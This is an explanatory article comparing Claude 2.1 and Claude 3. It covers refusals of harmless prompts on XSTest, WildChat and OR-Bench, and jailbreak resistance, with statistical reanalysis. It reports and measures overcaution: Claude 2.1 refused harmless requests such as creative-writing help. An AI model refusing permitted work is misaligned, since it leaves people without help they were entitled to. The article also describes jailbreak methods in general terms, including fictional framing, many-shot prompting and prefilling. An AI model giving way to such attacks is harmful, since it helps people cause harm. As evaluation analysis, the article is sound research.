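# Claude 3 versus Claude 2.1: Fewer Unnecessary Refusals and Jailbreak Resistance

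## Claude 2.1, Claude 3, refusals and jailbreaks: what the comparison involves

Claude is a series of large language models developed and sold by the American company Anthropic. A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word, which lets it answer questions and write prose and code. On 4 March 2024 Anthropic announced the third generation, Claude 3, and reported that the new models refused harmless requests far less often than their predecessor, Claude 2.1. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), Anthropic's technical document accompanying the release, reports that refusals on one set of about two hundred harmless prompts fell from 35.1% with Claude 2.1 to 9% with the largest new model.

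Users had asked for fewer refusals. The same training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and can make it refuse harmless ones, so a company that reduces unnecessary refusals may also weaken the necessary ones. That could make the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are inputs built to make a model answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. The comparison therefore involves whether Claude 3 was easier to jailbreak than Claude 2.1 and, if so, whether the reduction in refusals was the reason.

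### The models

Anthropic released Claude 2, which researchers often call Claude 2.0, in July 2023 and Claude 2.1 four months later. Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* describes 2.1 as a set of additions to Claude 2, not a new base model (a model that has learned from text but has not yet had the further training that shapes its behavior). The most visible addition concerned the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Claude 2 could already handle 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 words, but Anthropic offered only 100,000 tokens until it released 2.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) also lists as improvements a reduction in invented facts and the addition of system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model before a conversation begins.

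Claude 3 came in three sizes, called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic states that the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, rises from Haiku to Opus, but doesn't give the numbers. The prices give a rough idea of the spread. In *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) listed $0.25 per million input tokens for Haiku, $3 for Sonnet and $15 for Opus.

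| Model | Release | Context window at release | Place in the line-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 11 July 2023 | 100,000 tokens | Main model of its generation |
| Claude 2.1 | 21 November 2023 | 200,000 tokens | Update of Claude 2.0 on the same base |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13 March 2024 | 200,000 tokens | Smallest and cheapest |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 March 2024 | 200,000 tokens | Middle |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 200,000 tokens | Largest and most capable |

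Claude 3 comprises three models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and the choice among them affects the result of a comparison with Claude 2.1. Anthropic treats Sonnet as the most direct successor of Claude 2. On a test of multilingual knowledge and reasoning, Claude 2.1 scored 63.4%, Haiku 65.2%, Sonnet 69.0% and Opus 79.1%, so Haiku is about as capable as the old model and Opus is well ahead of it. Opus also wrongly refused fewer harmless prompts than Haiku and Sonnet did. A study that tests only Opus against Claude 2.1 therefore compares models that differ in ability as well as in readiness to refuse.

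Anthropic has withdrawn both Claude 2 models, so outsiders cannot run new attacks on them. The comparison therefore depends on measurements that researchers made while the models were available.

### How a model comes to refuse, and why Claude 2.1 refused too much

A base model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not, and has no particular tendency to refuse. Anthropic describes two kinds of further training that change this. In the first, paid workers compare the model's answers and choose the better ones, and also try to provoke bad ones. Training then pushes the model towards the answers they preferred. The second is Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic steers training with a written list of principles, some of them drawn from documents such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Under these principles, the model should not, among other things, help anyone act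 illegally or unethically. For Claude 3, Anthropic kept most of the list it had published in May 2023 and named one new principle, on respect for people with disabilities. That principle has no evident bearing on refusals, so the drop in refusals probably came from somewhere else in the training.

Some refusals begin outside the model. Automated systems check prompts against Anthropic's usage policy. When a prompt looks like a violation, they add an instruction that tells the model to answer more cautiously, and in severe cases they block the answer altogether. A tester who sees only the reply may not be able to tell whether the model or the checks caused a refusal, and Anthropic can adjust the checks without changing the model. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* covers a much later model, from 2026, whose users blamed an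 updated policy classifier for blocking harmless requests. Claude 2.1 drew the same complaint, but the Opus 4.7 users attributed the problem to the checks rather than to the model's training.

Anthropic acknowledges that training a model to be more responsive can make it lean towards harmful behaviour, while training it too hard on harmlessness can make it withhold information from people whose requests are innocent. Claude 2.1 had the second problem. In the Claude 3 announcement, reprinted by AIwire (2024), Anthropic concedes that earlier Claude models "often made unnecessary refusals that suggested a lack of contextual understanding." It gives the example of a harmless request for help with a science-fiction novel, which Claude 2.1 declined on ethical grounds and Opus answered with an outline. Anthropic chose this example, so it shows that such refusals happened but not how often they did.

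The best-documented case of reluctance in Claude 2.1 had a different cause. In November 2023 Gregory Kamradt, an outside tester, hid a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco in a long collection of essays about startups, then asked the model about it. Claude 2.1 often replied that the essays did not settle the question. Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* confirms the behaviour and reports the company's own experiment, which inserted an invented holiday into the text of an appropriations bill. When Anthropic asked about a sentence that did belong to one of the essays, the model answered correctly wherever that essay appeared in the long text. The model was therefore reluctant to rely on sentences that looked out of place. Anthropic attributes this to having trained Claude 2.1 not to make claims that a document did not support.

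This was caution about accuracy, not harm. The complaint that Claude 2.1 "refused too much" therefore covers at least two habits, and only one of them could plausibly protect against misuse. If Anthropic had fixed only the habit Kamradt found, Claude 3 would have been no more useful to someone looking for dangerous instructions.

Anthropic raised Claude 2.1's score on Kamradt's test from 27% to 98% without changing the model. It began the model's reply with a sentence announcing that the most relevant sentence would follow, which was enough to overcome the model's reluctance to answer in this test. Developers call this technique prefilling. The user supplies the opening words of the answer, and the model continues from there. Anthropic put a similar sentence at the end of the prompt when it tested recall in Claude 3, explaining that this reduces refusals. An attacker can also try prefilling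 on a harmful request, and researchers would need to measure how well it works there.

### The terms

Two requests will serve as examples throughout. A programmer asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Someone else asks how to kill a neighbour without getting caught. A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will treat the two requests alike.

A refusal is a reply that declines the request, and a refusal rate is the share of a set of prompts that a model declines. The rate means little without knowing what the prompts are. A 30% refusal rate on questions like the programmer's is a serious fault, while the same rate on questions like the would-be murderer's would mean that the model answered 70% of them.

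Over-refusal, also called unnecessary, incorrect or false refusal, means declining a harmless request such as the programmer's. Anthropic defines it as the model refusing a prompt because it wrongly classified the prompt as a violation of the usage policy. Kamradt's result would not count under this definition, since the model in his test never treated the question as unsafe.

Harmful compliance is answering the question about the neighbour when a person asks it directly. A jailbreak is an attempt to get the same answer by other means, such as wrapping the question in a fictional scene or filling a long prompt with examples of an assistant that complies with everything. Tests for the two measure different things, because a model may decline the plain question every time and still answer it when someone uses a jailbreak.

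Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer that a judge counts as harmful. If a researcher tries an attack on 200 harmful requests and the judge marks 30 of the answers as harmful, the ASR is 15%. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model, and judges disagree. To score refusals, Anthropic used a second model to grade the replies and also searched them for phrases typical of refusals. The phrase search will count a reply that apologises and then answers in full as a refusal, and it will miss a polite evasion that contains none of the expected phrases.

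The ASR also depends on the attempt budget, the number of tries the attacker gets per request. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 2%, an attacker succeeds 2% of the time with one try and about 87% of the time with a hundred, against the same model. Real tries are seldom independent, so the formula is only a guide, but two published ASRs can differ greatly just because their budgets differ.

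### Three things that may have happened

Anthropic's refusal figures are compatible with three quite different changes in the models.

Claude 3 may be less inclined than Claude 2.1 to refuse requests of any kind, in which case it would answer more harmful requests as well as more harmless ones. Another possibility is that it is better at telling the two apart, so that it answers more harmless requests but no more harmful ones. Jailbreak resistance may also have risen or fallen for reasons unrelated to refusals, such as a larger network or a greater ability to follow complicated instructions.

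| What changed | Python process | Killing a neighbour, asked directly | Killing a neighbour, asked through a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Refuses less | Refuses less | Probably gives way more often |
| Better discrimination | Refuses less | Refuses as much as before, or more | Gives way no more often |
| Unrelated change in resistance | No prediction | No prediction | Gives way more or less often, for another reason |

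Suppose an old model refuses 30 of 100 harmless requests and 95 of 100 harmful ones. A new model whose threshold has shifted toward answering might refuse 10 of the harmless requests and 80 of the harmful ones, while a new model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones might refuse 10 and 95. Refusals of harmless requests drop from 30 to 10 in both cases, so that number alone can't distinguish the two new models. Both changes can also occur together, and they probably do when a company retrains the whole model.

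Anthropic claims that the Claude 3 models are better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, recognising real harm while refusing harmless prompts less often. It reports refusal rates on both toxic and harmless prompts, which is the right kind of evidence for distinguishing better discrimination from a general drop in refusals. These rates don't measure jailbreak resistance, the last column of the table, because toxic prompts from ordinary users are seldom engineered attacks.

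A low refusal rate on harmless prompts is an especially poor guide to jailbreak resistance. For a separate test in which workers tried to draw false or harmful statements out of several models, Anthropic included a "helpful-only" model trained without its honesty and harmlessness measures. Such a model would presumably refuse almost no harmless prompts, but it would also offer almost no resistance to attackers, who would hardly need a jailbreak. A model that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless.

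Between the extremes, refusing less could make a model easier or harder to jailbreak. If a jailbreak works by pushing a model from refusing to answering, a model that starts closer to answering needs less of a push, so looser refusals should make attacks easier. But a model that refuses because a prompt contains the word "kill" is easy to get around, since the attacker can use another word. A model that responds to what the person is trying to do would answer the programmer and still refuse the reworded question about the neighbour. On that view, Claude 2.1's over-refusals were a symptom of shallow safety training, and a model that refused less could be harder to jailbreak. Neither argument is strong enough to settle the question without measurements.

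The first step is to check the drop in refusals independently, because Anthropic chose the tests and reported the results. If outsiders cannot reproduce the drop, there is no loosening whose effects need explaining. The second step is to compare attack results for both generations, which is useful only if the harmful requests, judge and attempt budget match or the differences can be accounted for. The last step is to ask whether the drop in refusals caused any change in jailbreak resistance. Even a clean difference in attack success rate between Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 would have several possible causes, because Anthropic changed the models' sizes, training data and ability to follow instructions in the same release that reduced refusals.

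## Reading Anthropic's own refusal figures

Anthropic tested Claude 3 for unnecessary refusals on three sets of prompts. The fall from 35.1% to 9% comes from one of those sets and applies only to Opus.

That set is XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as the question about killing a Python process. Paul Röttger and colleagues published it in 2023, and Anthropic used about two hundred of its prompts. Because the prompts are designed to draw refusals from overcautious models, a 35% refusal rate on XSTest does not mean that Claude 2.1 refused a third of its users' requests.

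WildChat is closer to ordinary use. It holds 570,000 logged conversations between people and OpenAI's ChatGPT, including ambiguous requests, political discussions and people who switch language or subject halfway through. Some of the messages are toxic. Anthropic tested its models on toxic and non-toxic prompts separately, reasoning that a good model refuses most of the toxic ones and few of the others.

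Anthropic assembled the third set itself, using feedback from customers and users, out of harmless prompts that Claude 2.1 tended to refuse.

### Results by model

In March 2024 Anthropic presented most of its refusal results as charts. Its *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, published three months later, gives percentages for the Claude 3 models and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and an October addendum adds an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The refusal tables in both addenda leave out Claude 2.1, so its figures below come from the March document and press coverage.

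| Model | XSTest (harmless) refused | WildChat non-toxic refused | WildChat toxic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 35.1% | about 25% | charted only |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% | 6.6% | 90.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.6% | 8.8% | 93.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.3% | 11.9% | 92.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1.7% | 11.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 4.3% | 5.3% | 89.2% |

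Opus refused 9% of XSTest prompts according to the March document and 8.3% according to the addendum, a difference of one or two replies on two hundred prompts.

Sonnet, the direct successor of Claude 2, refused about as many XSTest prompts as Claude 2.1 did, and so did Haiku. Anthropic acknowledged this in March, when it wrote that Opus had improved on both Claude 2 and the other Claude 3 models. Anthropic was less careful in its launch announcement, reprinted as AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), where it claimed that all three models are significantly less likely to refuse prompts that border on the system's guardrails. On XSTest, the closest thing Anthropic had to a public test of such prompts, that claim holds only for Opus.

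Of the three Claude 3 models, Opus refused WildChat's non-toxic prompts most often and Haiku least often, though all three refused far less often than Claude 2.1. The two tests probably reward different things. To pass XSTest, a model has to recognize when an alarming word has an innocent meaning, and Anthropic credits Opus with understanding this better. Few ordinary conversations depend on such a word, so a model can lower its WildChat refusal rate by being more willing to answer. Anyone who compares attacks on Haiku or Sonnet with attacks on Claude 2.1 is therefore studying models that became more willing to answer in everyday conversation but stayed just as likely to refuse harmless prompts containing alarming words.

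The two tests also explain a discrepancy in the press. A launch report on Techyes says Anthropic's bar chart of incorrect refusals shows around 25% for Claude 2.1 and near or below 10% for the Claude 3 models. The Claude 3 bars fit the WildChat non-toxic figures of 6.6%, 8.8% and 11.9%. They cannot be XSTest results, because Sonnet and Haiku both refused more than 30% of prompts on that test. Both figures for Claude 2.1 are right, but they measure refusals on different sets of prompts.

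### How certain the XSTest drop is

Anthropic published no margin of error for the drop, but a reader can work one out. Take 200 prompts, a refusal rate of 0.351 for Claude 2.1 and one of 0.09 for Opus. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.351 × 0.649 / 200 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 200) ≈ 0.039

and the 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed drop of 26.1 percentage points, from about 18 to 34 points. Both models answered the same prompts, which usually narrows the interval. If Opus refused only prompts that Claude 2.1 had also refused, it shrinks to about 20 to 32 points. Chance in the choice of prompts can't account for a drop of that size.

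The same calculation gives a rise of 1.5 points for Sonnet and a fall of 2 points for Haiku, each with a margin of about 9 points either way. Neither model differs detectably from Claude 2.1.

These intervals treat the prompts as a random sample of all harmless prompts that sound dangerous. If several prompts rely on the same trick, such as an innocent sense of "kill", a model will tend to pass or fail them together, and the true uncertainty is larger. The intervals also don't account for scoring errors. Anthropic later began publishing margins of error itself. Its *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of benign requests, plus or minus 0.09 points. That test is different and evidently easier, so its rates can't be used to compare the 2024 models.

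### Better judgement or a lower threshold

Only WildChat, of the three sets, could show whether a model has become better at telling which prompts to refuse or is just more willing to answer, because the other two include no prompts that a model ought to refuse. The Claude 3 models refused between 90% and 94% of the toxic prompts. Anthropic uses a chart to support its claim that they are better at telling which prompts to refuse, but gives no percentages in the text.

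Signal detection theory offers a way to judge what that chart would have to show. Psychologists use it to separate how well a witness tells two things apart from how readily he says yes. Applied here, it gives

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of toxic prompts that a model refuses, *F* is the share of non-toxic prompts that it refuses, and *z* converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher *d′* means better discrimination. A model that only changes its threshold moves *H* and *F* together and keeps the same *d′*.

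For Opus, *z*(0.920) is 1.41 and *z*(0.119) is −1.18, so *d′* is about 2.6. Claude 2.1 refused roughly 25% of non-toxic prompts, and *z*(0.25) is −0.67, so it would have needed to refuse about 97% of toxic prompts to match Opus's *d′*. Opus is better at telling toxic prompts from non-toxic ones if Claude 2.1 refused fewer than that, and worse if it refused more. The corresponding thresholds are about 99% for Sonnet and 98% for Haiku, so Claude 2.1 could have been better than either only by refusing nearly every toxic prompt. The method assumes two bell curves of equal width, and the 25% is an estimate read from a chart, so a result within a point or two of a threshold would not show which model is better.

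Anthropic's later figures include a case where the threshold did move. Between June and October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 11.0% to 5.3% on non-toxic prompts and from 96.4% to 89.2% on toxic ones, while its *d′* fell from about 3.0 to 2.9. Most of the fall in unnecessary refusals therefore came with a fall in refusals of toxic prompts. This happened a generation later and proves nothing about Claude 2.1 and Claude 3, but it shows that a company can make a model more agreeable in this way without intending to make it less careful.

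"Toxic" is also an imprecise label. An abusive or obscene message may ask for nothing dangerous, and refusing it may be a mistake. Opus did not refuse 8% of toxic prompts, but that does not mean it complied with harmful requests 8% of the time. For the same reason, refusing every toxic prompt would not be ideal.

### How Anthropic counted refusals

Anthropic graded the WildChat replies with a second model. It doesn't say whether the XSTest rates came from that model or from the search for refusal phrases, or how often the two methods agreed.

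Anthropic gave the grading model a few worked examples, which influence what it labels a refusal. Different examples could change how it labels a reply that answers half the question, or one that answers a tamer question than the user asked. If the grader makes errors at the same rates on both models, the improvement will look smaller than it is. Suppose it catches 90% of real refusals and wrongly flags 5% of real answers. A model that truly refuses 35% of prompts will score about 35%, and one that truly refuses 10% will score 13.5%, so a true gap of 25 points will be measured as about 21.

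Grading errors that depend on a model's style can make a new model look more improved than it is. If Claude 2.1 tended to open useful answers with an apology or a warning and Claude 3 did not, a search for refusal phrases would record an improvement when only the preamble had changed. There is some reason to suspect such errors with Claude 2.1. Anthropic tested it on 150 factual questions, many of them very obscure, and found it significantly more likely than Claude 2.0 to decline to answer instead of stating something false. "I'm not able to confirm that" is an honest reply, but it looks much like a refusal. Some of Claude 2.1's 25% refusal rate on ordinary conversations may be uncertainty about facts that a grader mistook for caution about harm.

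The way a reply is phrased can also distort the results for toxic prompts, making the model look better than it is. A phrase search can count a reply as a correct refusal when it begins with a disclaimer and then complies.

### Testing a successor on its predecessor's mistakes

More basically, the internal set can show an improvement where there is none. If the old and new models each refuse 100 of the same 1,000 harmless prompts, with 40 refusals in common, neither is better. But on a test built from the 100 prompts the old model refused, the old model scores 100% refusals and the new one 40%, an apparent improvement of 60 points. The test leaves out the 60 prompts that only the new model refuses.

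Even Claude 2.1 would probably refuse fewer of the listed prompts on a second run. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt may be on the list because the model happened to refuse it and a customer complained.

Anthropic also used the set to guide what it describes as targeted improvements to Claude 3. This is a sensible way to fix a product, but it makes the set a poor measure of the improvement, since a developer who works through a list of failures will do well on that list. To its credit, Anthropic doesn't quote a percentage for this set. It prints sample prompts that Claude 2.1 tended to refuse or avoid and Opus answered, including the science-fiction novel and two other pieces of creative writing.

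XSTest does not have this bias, because Röttger's group did not base it on Claude 2.1's failures. But it was public before Claude 3 came out, so Anthropic could have tuned its models on it. The scores of Sonnet and Haiku make it unlikely that it did, at least for the family as a whole.

### What Anthropic measured on harm

Anthropic doesn't discuss the most relevant figure in its 2024 documents. It comes from the adversarial test that included a helpful-only model, in which crowdworkers chose the less harmful of two answers. Anthropic reports these harmlessness win rates for models compared against Opus.

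| Model | Win rate against Opus |
|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 52% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 50% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 47% |
| Helpful-only model | 17% |

The workers preferred Claude 2.1's reply slightly more often than Opus's. Anthropic gives a formula that links win rates to Elo scores, the chess rating it used for human preferences in earlier technical reports. By that formula, Claude 2.1 is about 35 points ahead of Opus, and Opus is about 275 points ahead of the helpful-only model. Any loss of harmlessness from Claude 2.1 to Opus is small compared with the gap between Opus and a model with no harmlessness training.

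Claude 3's apparent loss may not be real. Anthropic does not report how many comparisons the workers made, and with fewer than about 385, a win rate of 55% is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The scoring also favours a model that refuses too much, because someone asked to pick the less harmful of two replies will usually choose a flat refusal over a careful answer, even when the answer is harmless. Still, Claude 3 did not come out ahead in conversations where people were trying to make the models misbehave, and these are closer to jailbreaking than anything in WildChat.

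Anthropic's safety staff also tested the new models in conversations that combined images and text on subjects such as weapons, fraud and violent extremism. Opus responded harmlessly to 370 of 378 prompts (97.9%) and Sonnet to 375 (99.2%). Two equally reliable models would differ by at least this much in roughly one trial in four. Claude 2.1 could not take images, so the test has no baseline from the older generation.

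A biology trial gives some evidence about the safeguards. People who answered harmful biological questions with a version of the model stripped of its safeguards were slightly more accurate, and faster, than people who had only internet search. People who used the model with its safeguards on showed no improvement. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of them tried to get around a refusal, and it didn't test an equivalent group with Claude 2.1.

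None of these figures measures how often jailbreaks succeed. Anthropic lists jailbreaks among Claude 3's remaining weaknesses, alongside bias and factual errors, but reports no attack success rate for either generation. Its appendix on Claude 2.1 covers honesty and long documents and includes no test on harmful requests, so Anthropic had no published result for that model to repeat on Claude 3.

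## Checking the refusal figures against independent tests

Anthropic's figures left outsiders to check whether Claude 3 refused fewer harmless prompts on a test Anthropic had not chosen, and how often Claude 2.1 refused toxic prompts, which Anthropic showed only in a chart. *OR-Bench*, a test of over-refusal from UCLA and UC Berkeley, covers both. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) ran it on 32 models, including Claude 2.1, the three Claude 3 models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used no system prompts and set the models to pick the most likely words, which removes most of the variation between runs.

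### How OR-Bench works

Few ordinary prompts make a model refuse, so a random sample of them is a poor test of over-refusal. To get prompts that do, Cui and colleagues first had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, including violence, privacy, illegal activity and sexual content. Mixtral then rewrote each one as five prompts that should be safe to answer but still sound alarming. For instance, a question about breaking into a house became one from a person who had lost their own keys.

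Some of the rewrites were still harmful, so the researchers had three other models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) classify every prompt by majority vote. These moderators sometimes flagged a prompt because of a single word such as "illegal". To correct for this, a model without safety training answered each flagged prompt, and the prompt counted as harmless if the moderators judged the answer safe. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, and the rejected ones supplied a separate set of about 600 toxic prompts.

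Cui and colleagues also made a smaller, harder test by randomly selecting about 1,000 harmless prompts that at least three leading models had refused.

In a comparison with expert labels, the moderators passed 16% of toxic prompts as safe and blocked 4% of safe ones. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 rewrites are toxic, which the researchers think is an overestimate. The moderators then pass 864 of the 900 safe prompts and 16 of the 100 toxic ones, so 1.8% of the "harmless" set is toxic. That matters little for the full 80,000, but it could matter more for the hard subset, because a harmful prompt wrongly passed as safe is the kind that several models would refuse. Some of the published examples are also debatable. One asks for misleading information about marginalized communities that the user "should be aware of", and a careful model might reasonably hesitate over it.

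### What the refusals fell to

| Model | Refused, 80,000 harmless prompts | Refused, hard subset | Accepted, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 52.9% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.9% | 96.2% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.0% | 91.0% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | not reported | 43.8% | 3.0% |

Claude 2.1's overall refusal rate on the full set was 52.9%. Cui and colleagues put it at "as much as" 73% in their main text, but that is its rate in the worst category, illegal activity (73.7%).

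On OR-Bench's 80,000 prompts, Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet refused about 60% less often than Claude 2.1, and Opus refused more than 80% less often. This confirms the drop Anthropic reported. Haiku's and Sonnet's results resemble those on WildChat rather than those on XSTest, probably because many OR-Bench prompts concern sensitive subjects but don't rely on words with double meanings.

The researchers counted refusals on the full set by searching replies for stock phrases such as "I apologize". On a sample of Opus's replies, this method classed 88.0% as refusals, and GPT-4, used as a judge, classed 88.2%. They published no such check for Claude 2.1, and phrase searches can be inaccurate. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared a phrase search with human labels on unsafe requests and found that it mistook about a third of compliant replies for refusals. If Claude 2.1 often apologized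 and then answered, its measured refusal rate of 52.9% is too high. But about 60% of its apparent refusals would have to be answers for its true rate to match Haiku's, and an error that large is unlikely.

### Why the OR-Bench researchers doubted Anthropic

Cui and colleagues wrote that, despite Anthropic's claims, Claude 3 refused more harmless prompts than other companies' models. In support, they noted that Opus had been too conservative to use as a moderator. It agreed with Llama 3 70B on only 56% of prompts and with Gemini 1.5 Pro on 53%, while the moderators they kept agreed with each other on more than 80%. They also pointed out that Anthropic's later document on Claude 3.5 Sonnet reports high over-refusal for Claude 3.

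The OR-Bench figures support Anthropic's claim that Claude 3 makes fewer unnecessary refusals than Claude 2.1. The comparison with other companies' models is also sound, since Opus refused 9.0% of the full set, while Llama 3 70B refused 2.2% and the latest GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.9%. Anthropic's later document shows high XSTest refusals for Haiku and Sonnet, but not for Opus.

The moderation evidence is weaker still, because a model that labels a prompt toxic may answer it anyway. How often a model refuses to judge text also does not predict how often it refuses users. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge of other models' replies for *HELM Safety*, a set of safety tests from Stanford. It failed to grade 27% of the hardest batch, and refusals caused most such failures across the judges tested. Yet on OR-Bench's hard subset, it refused the fewest harmless prompts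 of any Claude model.

The strongest-looking evidence against Anthropic is Opus's 91.0% on the hard subset, and most of that comes from the way the researchers selected the prompts. Opus was one of the models whose refusals put a prompt in the subset. Cui and colleagues name five others, and the six refused the following shares of the prompts they had helped to select:

| Model used in the selection | Refused, hard subset |
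|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 46.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 12.7% |

These rates add up to 372%, so an average of 3.7 of the six models refused each hard prompt. A prompt needed three refusals to qualify, and most of those must have come from the three strictest models. Opus refuses 9% of the full set and 91% of the hard subset, but the second figure is inflated because Opus's own refusals helped select the prompts. Cui and colleagues call the hard-subset results "amplified" and recommend the full set as a guide to normal use.

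Opus is named among the models used to select the subset, but Claude 2.1, Haiku, Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are not, so the subset is biased against Opus in particular. This makes Opus's refusal rate look closer to Claude 2.1's than it was and exaggerates the improvement from Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Opus and sexual content

Opus answered more toxic prompts than Claude 2.1, Haiku or Sonnet. The percentages by category suggest that the toxic set had about 680 prompts, not the round figure of 600, which would mean Opus answered 13 and Claude 2.1 answered none. Two equally strict models would produce a 13 to 0 split about once in 4,000 comparisons, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

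Nine of the 13 were sexual prompts.

| Model | Refused, harmless sexual prompts (hard subset) | Accepted, toxic sexual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 94.9% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 39.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.1% | 12.3% |

Outside this category, Opus behaved much like the smaller Claude 3 models. Its average refusal rate over the other nine categories of the hard subset was 94.8%, the same as Sonnet's. On the toxic prompts, it answered two about hate, two about violence, and none in the remaining seven categories. Claude 2.1 answered none of these roughly 600 prompts, but chance would produce a difference this large about one time in eight.

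Results on AdvBench, a second and widely used set of harmful requests, fit this pattern. AdvBench contains less about sensitive subjects such as sex, and Opus accepted 0.4% of its requests, compared with 1.9% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. Cui and colleagues attribute the general gap between the two sets to OR-Bench's greater diversity, including its sexual topics.

On the full set of 80,000, refusals fell from Claude 2.1 to Opus in all ten categories, not just sexual content. The drops ranged from 29 points (self-harm) to 59 points (sexual content). Sexual content stands out in the hard subset and the toxic set, where Opus still refused nearly everything else.

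It is unclear how much harm the nine answers did. One published example from the toxic sexual category asks about discreet ways of having sex in public, which is much less serious than a request for a weapon. Other companies' models varied widely in this category, with Llama 3 70B accepting 55.7% of the prompts, GPT-4o 46.8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro none. Xie and colleagues connect GPT-4o's openness about adult subjects to a policy OpenAI published in May 2024, which permits such discussion. Opus's change may likewise reflect a decision about what to allow rather than a failure to recognise harm, though the OR-Bench data can't establish that. Either way, the change gives little reason to expect that Opus would be easier to talk into helping with violence or fraud.

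### Threshold or discrimination

OR-Bench gives Claude 2.1's refusal rates for both kinds of prompt, which is what Anthropic's published percentages lacked for computing its *d′*, the difference between *z*(toxic refused) and *z*(harmless refused). A companion quantity measures the threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses it for refusals in the same way:

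*c* = −½ [*z*(toxic refused) + *z*(harmless refused)]

A lower *c* means a greater tendency to refuse whatever the prompt.

Claude 2.1 refused every toxic prompt, so the *z*-score of its refusal rate is infinite. Statisticians avoid this by slightly adjusting perfect scores. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) adds half a case to the count and one case to the total, which turns 600 out of 600 into 600.5/601. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) replaces a perfect score with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, here 599.5/600. Both give 99.92%, a *z* of 3.14.

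| Model | *z*(toxic refused) | *z*(harmless refused, hard subset) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 3.14 (corrected) | 2.88 | 0.3 | −3.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.75 | 1.77 | 1.0 | −2.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2.75 | 1.59 | 1.2 | −2.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.07 | 1.34 | 0.7 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.88 | −0.16 | 2.0 | −0.9 |

Every Claude 3 model has a higher *d′* than Claude 2.1, but the Claude 2.1 value is too uncertain to show that the newer models were better at telling toxic prompts from harmless ones. The two corrections give similar values only because both assume that Claude 2.1 would have accepted about half a prompt in 600. Its true acceptance rate could have been much lower or a good deal higher. A model that accepts 0.5% of toxic prompts still has about a 5% chance of refusing 600 in a row.

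| Assumed true acceptance of toxic prompts by Claude 2.1 | *d′*, hard subset | *d′*, full set of 80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | −0.3 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 1,200 (the standard correction) | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 4.2 |

Depending on the assumption, Claude 2.1 either could not tell hard harmless prompts from toxic ones or did so better than Sonnet. Its score on the harmless prompts is almost as fragile, since it depends on two or three answers out of about a thousand.

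The full set is a better basis for comparison because Claude 2.1 refused only about half of it and Opus had no part in choosing the prompts. On this set, Haiku and Sonnet both have a *d′* of 3.6 and Opus has 3.4. To match Opus, Claude 2.1 would have to accept no more than about one toxic prompt in 4,000, and to match Haiku or Sonnet, one in 7,000. Nobody can measure rates that low with 600 prompts. Such rates are possible for a model as strict as Claude 2.1, but it seems more likely that Claude 3 discriminated somewhat better. This conclusion is tentative because the researchers scored the full set by phrase search and the toxic set with GPT-4, and because at such extremes the result depends on the far tails of two bell curves that nobody has checked.

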